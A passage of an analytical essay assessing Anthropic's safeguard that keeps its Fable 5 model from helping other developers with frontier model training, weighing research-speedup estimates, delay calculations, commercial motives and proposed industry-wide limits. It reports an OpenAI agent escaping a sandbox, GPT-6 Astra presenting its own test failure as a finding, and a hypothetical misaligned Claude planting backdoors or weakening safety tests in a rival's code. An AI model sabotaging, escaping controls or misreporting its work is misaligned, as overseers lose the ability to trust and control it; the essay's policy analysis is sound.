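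The second step takes account of computing power. Researchers who work faster still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With the same number of chips, the pace of progress rises to

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times its former level

At that pace, a laboratory would do in a year what used to take about 21 months. That would still be below Anthropic's threshold, which on these assumptions requires each researcher to achieve about 3.5 times as much.

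The estimate could easily be too high. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers' code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value lowers Kwa's estimate of researcher output to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value because it has become easy or fun. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, but according to the note, others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

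Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By Greenblatt's estimate, that would make progress 2.1 times as fast as before, just over the threshold. But Anthropic expects the true figure was lower, and self-reports can be unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

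There is decent evidence for the modest claim that recent models speed up AI development. Full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its successor by itself, had not happened, as Anthropic said in the article that Willison found unconvincing.

There is much less evidence on how much Fable 5 adds for another developer, who can still use weaker models. Kwa's figures allow a crude upper estimate. In the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they produced 2.5 times as much code as before AI. The same two steps convert this to a research pace about 1.3 times that before AI, compared with 1.8 times after the Mythos class arrived. A laboratory that went back to those Opus models for all its work would lose about a quarter of its pace. The loss from the safeguard should be smaller, because Opus 4.8 is better than those models, the safeguard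 covers only part of a laboratory's work, and some of the growth in code came from people learning to use the tools rather than from better models.

### What the newer tests found

By August, Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion. It still judged the risk from automated research to be low, but its task-based tests were no longer informative and it saw "early signs of potential acceleration". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also developed, but not released, a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's later internal figures may therefore partly reflect models that no outsider can use.

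The September system card includes results from CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from its own past problems. A model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at an earlier date. It has to find the cause of a fault, and another model grades its answer against the cause that Anthropic's engineers later found. The engineer with the stalled training run needs similar help. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

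More surprisingly, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, which scored somewhat higher than Mythos 5. Opus 5 was also just ahead of Mythos 5 on the recalculated capability index (160.7 to 159.5), though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have lost points by running shorter investigations, and its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic gives no such explanation for Mythos 5's score.

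Since July, an engineer has been able to take a request that Fable 5 declined to Opus 5, which doesn't have the safeguard, and lose nothing on these two measures. The large gap on the training test was between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so it has little bearing on the choice users have had since then. Opus 5's results also make it harder to explain by ability alone why Anthropic restricts this work on Fable 5 but not on Opus 5.

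In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quotes in the same card, METR found that the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought this was consistent with an above-trend improvement in some skills relevant to AI research, though the model's training might have focused on similar tasks. But the model was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspected that its strengths were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it, because real research often provides less feedback than a test does, and getting that feedback takes more resources.

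The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the original technique's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The result is early and covers a single technique, but the experiment tests invention more directly than a contest with a fixed goal does.

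Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research, analysing data and designing charts. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

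In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

These weaknesses are strong evidence against full automation, but they matter less in judging the safeguard, which covers kernels, training infrastructure and similar engineering. In much of that work, a model can measure whether its change made the program faster, and the models are strongest on tasks where they can check their results this way.

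### Code, research work and the pace of progress

Anthropic's latest internal figures are much larger than those from June. In September, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

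A share of work is not a speedup. Suppose that Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace. The whole would then go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if Claude spends part of its time on projects nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

The code figure is even harder to interpret. Putting 45 into Kwa's calculation implies that researchers produce 6.7 times their former output and that progress is 2.8 times as fast as before, well past Anthropic's threshold. Yet on September 1, two-thirds of the way through that quarter, Anthropic reported that it still saw no sustained doubling. The filing may use a different measure of code from the June article, which would help to explain a jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter. Much of the new code may also be unnecessarily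 long or of little use. Kwa's method is most reliable for increases of around seven or eight times, and its results depend much more on its assumptions at 45.

It is also possible that progress did accelerate sharply over the summer. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would have trouble measuring a very recent acceleration.

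## The safety case for withholding help from other developers

Anthropic's safety argument depends on what other companies would do with Fable 5's help. In the system card, Anthropic refers readers to Section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, one of its regular published assessments of the dangers from all its models. The section is about a page long, and Anthropic wrote it four months before releasing Fable 5.

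### The argument in the February Risk Report

Most of the Risk Report is about harm that Claude could do or help a user do. Section 6.1 covers an indirect danger. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help other developers build equally risky ones sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The world could then become more dangerous even if Anthropic handled its own models perfectly.

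Anthropic listed three ways this might happen:

- Other developers distil Claude, which its terms prohibit.
- They learn Anthropic's methods from leaks, or work them out by studying its models.
- Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power lead suppliers to build more.

The list does not include engineering help, but in June Anthropic extended the same worry to customers who ask Claude to build part of a training system. This was reasonable, because its models had become much better at this work since February. However, Section 6.1 contains no estimate of how much a rival could gain from such help.

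Anthropic also wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development is harmful, and gave reasons on both sides in a footnote. It still treated acceleration as a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the direct risks from its models were low.

The August 2026 Risk Report was more worrying. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not plan to release Model 2, its stronger internal model, but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company several times concedes his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The August report's early signs of faster research make it more plausible that a model like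 Fable 5 can speed up a laboratory, but they concern Anthropic's own work, not a rival's.

The case for the safeguard needs five claims:

1. Faster AI progress leaves less time to make powerful models safe.
2. Some of Anthropic's competitors are less careful than Anthropic.
3. Fable 5 would speed those competitors up.
4. The safeguard takes that speedup away.
5. The competitors can't get similar help elsewhere.

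There is decent evidence that recent models speed up AI research, as the previous section explained. The other four claims are less certain.

### Whether slower progress is safer

In the footnote, Anthropic gives three reasons why acceleration may be dangerous. Safety researchers need models that are capable enough to be worth studying but too weak to do great harm, and fast progress gives them less time with such models. Developers get fewer chances to improve their protective measures before those measures have to work on much stronger systems. Governments and the public have less time to understand the technology and regulate it.

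Anthropic also gives three less familiar reasons in favor of fast progress. Democracies currently lead authoritarian governments in AI, and fast progress may preserve that lead. Today's training methods tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals, but later methods might not. Slow progress would also give manufacturers time to build far more chips, so highly advanced AI could improve even faster once it arrived and concentrate more power.

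Some of these reasons apply differently to slowing one particular rival. The argument about democracies supports withholding help from a Chinese laboratory but not from an American one. The argument about chips hardly matters if the safeguard delays a project by only a few weeks.

AI can also speed up safety research, as Anthropic's experiment with a group of Claude agents suggested. If safety work and other AI research speed up equally, researchers might get the same amount of safety work done in less time. But legislation doesn't speed up in the same way, and neither does learning how millions of people use a model.

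Progress seems to have sped up this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The average error per token fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

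The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing AI down "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. More time for safety work is probably valuable, but the condition matters because a single company gains little time by refusing to help others if they continue at nearly the same speed.

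### Whether the rivals are less careful

In February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reason: if some developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The safeguard fits this view, since Anthropic keeps developing its own models while trying not to help developers with weaker protections.

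The classifier does not consider a developer's safety record, so a laboratory with excellent protections loses the same help as one with none. Anthropic's point about its terms of service partly answers this objection. Companies that respect the terms already avoid using Claude to build competing models, so the classifier should mainly affect those willing to break them. A company that opens thousands of fraudulent accounts may well neglect safety too. But a company can break the terms without neglecting safety, and some affected customers, such as chip designers, may not be breaking them at all.

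Anthropic's largest rivals are not clearly reckless either. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The escape shows that OpenAI's controls failed, but the pause, which OpenAI says had "a real competitive cost", suggests that it took the failure seriously.

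Some developers are very likely less careful than Anthropic, since there are many of them and their practices vary. But in its explanation of the safeguard, Anthropic doesn't say which ones it has in mind, so it's hard to judge whether the safeguard affects them.

### How much delay the safeguard could cause

An invented example shows how the delay depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a rival's project would take 12 months without AI, and that Fable 5 makes 40% of the work three times as fast. The project then takes

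12 × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3) = 8.8 months

If the safeguard blocks all of that help, the rival switches to the next best model. If that model makes the same work twice as fast, the project takes 9.6 months, so the safeguard delays the rival by 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks. If another company's model makes the work 2.8 times as fast, the delay is only about 0.1 months, or three to four days.

| Speedup from the replacement | Length of the project | Delay from the safeguard |
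|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 12.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 times | 9.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 2.8 times | 8.9 months | 0.1 months |
| 3 times | 8.8 months | None |

The safeguard is equally strong in every row, but the delay ranges from more than three months to nothing, so the effect depends mainly on what else the rival can use. Even if Fable 5 could do its 40% of the work instantly, the project would still take 7.2 months, so a rival with a replacement that doubles its speed on that 40% would lose at most 2.4 months.

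The real delay is probably shorter than the table's figures, because the safeguard covers only part of the work that Fable 5 can speed up. If a quarter of that work is on pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure and accelerators, the delay with the twofold replacement falls from 0.8 months to 0.2, or about six days.

A rival can also disguise some requests. An engineer who wants to split a giant language model over thousands of chips could ask only how to divide one large multiplication among eight processors, then work out the rest alone. This takes time and requires someone who already understands how the pieces fit together, so the safeguard would still slow the rival somewhat.

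The estimate could also be too low. It treats the project as a series of tasks done one after another, but in a real laboratory a single fault in the training software can hold up everyone. Small delays can add up, too. Losing 0.8 months on each of three successive models would put the rival 2.4 months behind.

The safeguard would be much more effective as a rule for the whole industry than as one company's policy. If every leading developer withheld the same help, the rival would be much closer to the top row of the table. In the Risk Report, Anthropic makes a related distinction between the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if all developers had similar models and practices.

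### What a blocked developer could use instead

In June, a developer who couldn't get Fable 5's help could use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were noticeably weaker than Fable 5 at long engineering tasks, so the second row of the table is probably a better guide to June than the third. But no published test measures how much AI help speeds up a whole frontier project.

The gap did not last long, because in July Anthropic released Opus 5, which lacks the safeguard and roughly matched Fable 5 on Anthropic's own measures of research ability. Excluding the June suspension, Fable 5 had been available for no more than about five weeks by then.

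By December, developers could still use Opus 5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest Fable models may be further ahead, judging by the METR and Epoch AI tests described earlier. So the safeguard on Fable 5 probably has little effect now, but the one on Fable 5.1 may matter more for some training work.

The largest laboratories also have models that they don't sell. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published figures include an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2. OpenAI's error also began to fall faster around February, four months before Anthropic released Fable 5, so OpenAI did not need Fable 5 to speed up. The safeguard would most hinder a developer that can afford a very large training run but has no strong model of its own. Some of the less careful developers Anthropic worries about may be in that position, but OpenAI and Google are not.

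### Rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 terms also prohibited customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. That output includes code the model writes for a rival's training system. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API prohibited using the service to develop competing models.

Both companies also plan for models that can improve AI, but their plans deal mostly with other dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security at its "High" level, where a model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. At the "Critical" level, where a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

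The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one capability level for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models at these levels. It also extended its safety reviews to large deployments inside the company.

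Neither framework singles out customers' questions about frontier training as something to block. That omission makes sense if the greatest danger is that someone steals the model or the developer loses control of it. But a customer whom Anthropic turns away may be able to get help from a competitor, even if the competitor's terms forbid it. The claim that rivals can't get similar help elsewhere is therefore the weakest part of Anthropic's argument.

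### Whether Anthropic should slow itself down

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected that the leading laboratory, Anthropic, keeps using its own model for frontier work. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own research is an obvious place to start slowing down. Its staff can use the model without this safeguard, and they do some of the most advanced work in the field.

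A defender of Anthropic can reply that if the most careful developer leads by a wide margin, it can stop to work on safety without a less careful one overtaking it. In February, Anthropic said it wanted to stay at the frontier partly so that it could make safety techniques cheap enough for competitors to adopt, study the dangers of very capable models directly, and advise governments with more credibility. It added that it would not preserve its position "at all costs".

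Suppose Anthropic will build a model with some dangerous ability in 18 months, and a less careful rival will do so in 24. The safeguard slows the rival by one month. The ability still arrives in 18 months, so the world gains no time before then. Anthropic's lead grows from six months to seven, but the extra month improves safety only if Anthropic uses it to delay riskier steps or do safety work it would otherwise have skipped.

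Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and does not plan to release Model 2, but a company can hold back a model and still use it to build the next one. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development, and in August it was not slowing down broadly. A rival that falls further behind might also spend less on safety to catch up.

Howard is therefore right that the safeguard does little to slow AI development as a whole. The reply supports a narrower claim, that the safeguard slightly lengthens the lead of a developer that may use that lead well. The calculation above suggests an extra lead of a few days to a few weeks for each project.

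### A misaligned Claude inside another laboratory

The system card contains a second possible reason for the safeguard, unrelated to speed. Anthropic assesses several "pathways" by which a misaligned Claude could contribute to a catastrophe. In Pathway 7, Claude undermines research at another well-funded AI developer.

An engineer at a rival lab might let Fable 5 write much of the lab's training software. If Fable 5 had harmful goals, it could weaken a safety test, hide a backdoor in the code, or add training examples that pass those goals on to the new model. The rival might then unknowingly release a dangerous model. In its February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic treats similar actions within its own company as separate risk pathways.

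Anthropic has more protection against sabotage by its models when they are used inside the company. According to the February Risk Report, people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, a Claude model checks proposed changes, and automated monitoring covers most internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic can't impose those checks on a rival, so a safeguard that keeps its most capable model away from a rival's training system removes one opportunity for sabotage.

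When Anthropic introduces the safeguard in the card, it doesn't give reduced risk as a reason for it. It mentions the safeguard again in its discussion of Pathway 7, apparently as one of the limits on where Fable 5 can work, so the reduced risk looks more like a side benefit than the main purpose.

The benefit is also limited because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, another Claude model. Anthropic found the two models similarly aligned, and it found Mythos 5 no better at acting covertly than earlier models. The rival therefore gets help from a less capable model, but not clearly a more trustworthy one. Pathway 7 already applied to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released without this safeguard, and Opus 5 doesn't have it either. If Anthropic had considered the danger urgent, it would presumably have restricted those models too. In June, it judged the overall risk of serious harm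 from misaligned actions by its models to be very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview.

Pathway 7 does have one advantage over the argument about speed. If a rival switches to an equally good model from another company, the safeguard gains no time, but it still makes the rival less dependent on Claude, so a hidden flaw in Claude would be less likely to spread through several laboratories at once.

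### Limits for every laboratory

Proposals from late 2026 would restrict the models laboratories train, not the help customers can get. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared way to measure those models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so the quality of its predictions is a good measure of progress.

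The measure, log-perplexity, is the model's average prediction error per token (the −log p used in pretraining) on text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, a developer would cross that range in about seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

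Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measures. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

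A shared limit would address the two main weaknesses of Anthropic's safeguard. Customers couldn't get around it by switching to another participating company, and the leading laboratory would have to obey it too. But it would bind only the companies that accept it. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

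Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 700. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.70 per token, and the other splits it into 1,300 and scores 0.54. The second looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this, but the laboratories would also need to use the same text.

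Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also described three drawbacks of limiting pretraining alone. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技), summarises these drawbacks.

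Pretraining error does not reflect what models learn after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with o3's 149. A limit on pretraining error could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

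Developers could also cheat by changing the training to worsen the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but catching subtler ones might require closely inspecting the training code and data.

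Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make misaligned behaviour more likely. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

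Larsen and colleagues also worry that if companies keep inventing better methods but can't use them in larger models, the unused methods will build up. Other developers could then steal them, or a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. That would bring back the danger of leaks that Anthropic described in February. They still think the proposal would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and better still if the proposal also limited research into new pretraining methods.

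Kaplan wants developers to also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure would be especially useful for judging the safeguard on Fable 5. If laboratories measured the speedup the same way for different companies' models, outsiders could use real figures in the delay calculation instead of invented ones.

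## Competition, concentrated power and access for researchers

Some objections to the safeguard concern who profits from it, who decides what it covers, and which researchers lose help. These objections would remain even if outsiders could measure exactly how much the safeguard slows a rival.

### The commercial motive

Anthropic sells access to its models, and a company that builds a better one can take its customers. The safeguard makes that slightly harder. The timing also looked bad. Goldman reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. A company about to sell shares wants investors to believe that rivals won't easily catch up.

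The timing is weak evidence, though. In 2025, Anthropic's terms already banned customers from building competing models, so the company wanted this protection well before the filing.

Dean Ball charged that the hidden safeguard strengthened the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. His charge was more about credibility than motive, and it doesn't imply that the view is right. The safeguard gave people who already suspected this a good example. If they come to see safety restrictions as business tactics, they may also dismiss restrictions on hacking and biological weapons, where the evidence of danger is much stronger.

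According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought that Fable 5's other restrictions were crude but basically necessary, and that Anthropic had quickly done the right thing once it saw the reaction. Ball has since joined OpenAI. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he still cites the safeguard as an anticompetitive move presented as safety. He now works for a competitor of Anthropic, but he first made the charge while at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

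Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is entitled to refuse to help its competitors, whatever its motives. He accepts that the policy may be more about competition than safety, but still considers it reasonable.

This is a good defence of the restriction but a weaker defence of how Anthropic presented it. Mowshowitz himself complains that Anthropic lost trust by aggressively framing the safeguard as a pure safety measure. His complaint is a little unfair because the original card also cited the terms of service, though it put the safety argument first and gave it more space. If Anthropic had called the safeguard an ordinary business restriction, Ball's charge would have been much weaker.

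### What could tell the motives apart

An exemption for careful developers would be the clearest sign that Anthropic's motive was safety. Anthropic says it worries about developers whose safeguards don't match their models, so a laboratory that passed an outside safety audit should be able to get the restricted help. A company protecting its market would refuse even that laboratory. Anthropic has announced no such exemption. Audits take time to design, but by September the company had enrolled the first biologists in a programme that gives them looser safeguards.

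A limit on Anthropic's own use of the model for frontier research would also be strong evidence, because Anthropic would be giving up a lot. The lack of one is less informative, because a company would keep using the model this way whether it sincerely believed it was the most careful developer or only wanted to win.

One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted the laboratory with the top-ranked model to stop using it for frontier work while everyone else kept access, reasoning that the frontier would then by definition stop advancing. The frontier could still advance, because a second laboratory could use the top model to build a better one, which the first could then use.

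The wording of the API guide favours the commercial explanation. Anthropic defines the cybersecurity category by "cyber harm" and the biology category by "biological harm", but its definition of "frontier_llm" mentions competing models and the commercial terms, and no harm. Anthropic may have just wanted to tell customers which rule applied, but it is still odd to leave the danger out of the description of a safety measure.

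The safeguard's scope suggests that protecting revenue wasn't its main purpose. A start-up can ask Fable 5 to help write a coding agent that competes with Claude Code, and the safeguard shouldn't react as long as the start-up isn't training a frontier model. A company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue would probably have restricted this first. Anthropic did restrict accelerator design, even though better chips could lower its own costs. Concern about the pace of AI or about foreign adversaries explains that choice better than concern about sales does. Sales could still have been part of the reason, because some chip designers, such as Google, also sell competing models.

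Anthropic's decision not to restrict Opus 5 doesn't help to tell the two motives apart. Opus 5 roughly matched Fable 5 at research, so either motive would have been a reason to restrict it too.

Anthropic seems to have had a mixture of motives, as its own explanation implies, and there may be others. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that Anthropic had probably trained Fable 5 on internal documents, and that the model might reveal trade secrets to a rival's engineers. This is speculation, but protecting trade secrets would be a commercial reason that has little to do with the pace of AI.

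### Concentration of power

The LessWrong author makes two arguments about power. The first is that a small group at Anthropic, perhaps only its leaders, decided which uses of the best public model were acceptable, and AI research went overnight from a normal use to one listed alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The second is that the policy itself concentrates power. If Mythos-class models speed up AI development, withholding that help makes it harder for other laboratories, academics and open-source developers to catch up.

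The importance of the second argument depends on the size of the speedup, and the earlier estimate was that the safeguard delays each project by days to weeks. The delay is longer for universities and start-ups, which have no strong models of their own. The safeguard therefore adds little to Anthropic's lead over its largest rivals and more to the lead that a few large laboratories have over everyone else.

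Anthropic's best reply is that spreading a dangerous capability is also risky. Similarly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company won't pause its own work alone because the "least cautious" developers might catch up. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the safety research firm FAR.AI, says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

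A simple model shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose that n developers have a dangerous capability, and that each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the chance is about 6% with three developers and 45% with thirty.

The model leaves out the LessWrong author's main fear, which is what three developers might do if nobody else could check them. It also assumes that p stays the same as more developers join, which Lambert would dispute. He considers the people who spread and study AI outside the frontier laboratories crucial to keeping it safe, and they might find flaws that the laboratories miss. But the extra scrutiny would have to cut each developer's risk from 2% to about 0.2% for thirty developers to be no more dangerous than three, and nobody knows whether it would come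 close to doing that.

The first argument doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Axios quotes the objection that every sport separates the referee from the players. Anthropic is both here, because it writes the rule and runs the classifier while competing with some of the people it flags. It can fairly reply that it only declines to help with the research and doesn't forbid it, so anyone can take the work elsewhere. That reply would be weaker if other companies adopted the same policy.

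A government could decide what to restrict, but the suspension in June showed the drawbacks. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down, and Axios points out that governments may make such decisions in secret and with little public approval. Anthropic could take a smaller step by publishing a threshold for frontier work and letting outsiders check whether the classifier matches it. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that no company should build these safeguards alone and that laboratories and public researchers should share what they learn.

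### Open-model, academic and scientific work

Lambert most recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, so the safeguard restricted work close to his own. On the day of the release, he told readers he could not trust the best model in the world to help in his field. In a post that Goldman quotes, he called Anthropic "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety".

He accepts that Anthropic was within its rights. Part of his complaint was about the secrecy, and his remaining objection is to the attempt to control the technology. He doubts that any private company can keep sole control of something so powerful. He expects governments to want either to control it themselves or to have it open, and he thinks an open ecosystem would be far safer. Users can modify an open model and no company can withdraw it, but this also means that the developer can't take back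 the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. The argument about spreading capabilities therefore applies most to open models.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about medicine and joked on X about a model that becomes "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reaches the AI part of the project. He had argued for eight months that things were heading this way, and he believes that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall. The LessWrong author also counts the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the public critics.

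Neyshabur's example, a model that looks for signs of disease in brain scans, is outside the safeguard's stated scope because it isn't a frontier language model, but the engineering can be very similar. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how Mythos 5.1 sped up seven open biology models by up to 2.5 times, using custom kernels and other changes. This cut the estimated computing cost of some common analyses by 30–60%. Anthropic adds that academic laboratories often can't afford such work. The work was done on a standard Nvidia chip, so the safeguard would probably allow a similar request. It might not allow one from a university with less common accelerators, since Anthropic lists kernels for some of those as restricted.

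Other complaints concerned inference, which means running a finished model. Futurism quotes one organisation as saying the new model's filters were already affecting its research on running models on graphics processors. If the organisation wrote this before the reversal, it could not have seen a notice from the frontier LLM safeguard, so it had either guessed the cause or triggered a different classifier.

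Understanding AI reported that the hidden version of the safeguard caused difficulty for academics who only want to measure Fable 5. The visible notice solves most of that problem, but they still have to decide how to score an interrupted task. Suppose the classifier flags 10 of a test's 100 tasks and Opus receives them. If Fable 5 solves 72 of the other 90 and Opus solves 6 of the 10, the score is 80% with the flagged tasks excluded, 72% with them counted as failures, and 78% with Opus's answers included.

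| How the tester treats flagged tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 72% |
| Accept the answers from Opus | 78% |
| Leave them out | 80% |

Each choice is defensible. Anthropic counted interrupted tasks as failures on some of its tests of Fable 5.1 and accepted the replacement's answers on others. Two research groups could therefore publish scores eight points apart for the same model and the same answers.

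### Safety and interpretability research

Safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 because they rely heavily on coding agents and much of their work resembles frontier development. The hidden version of the safeguard could have misled them as well as slowed them down. If Fable 5 had written weak code for an experiment on data filtering, the code might have made the experiment fail, and the researcher might have concluded that filtering doesn't work.

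The visible notice removes that danger, and researchers have also had Opus 5 since July. They therefore have much less reason to hesitate than they did in June, though nobody has published a survey of whether they now use the Fable models more.

The safeguard could still work against its own purpose if it slows safety research more than frontier development. If it slowed frontier development by 1% and safety research by 2%, a dangerous model would arrive about 1% later, but researchers would have done about 1% less safety work by then. This could happen because the largest laboratories have their own strong models, while many safety researchers depend on models they can buy. The effect would reverse if the classifier rarely flagged safety work. Anthropic could check this by measuring and publishing how often the classifier flags known safety research groups.

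### Verification programmes

People who work in cybersecurity can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, one of which is open to independent researchers on a paid plan. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It normally keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. For the highest level, it reviews each new organisation with the US government.

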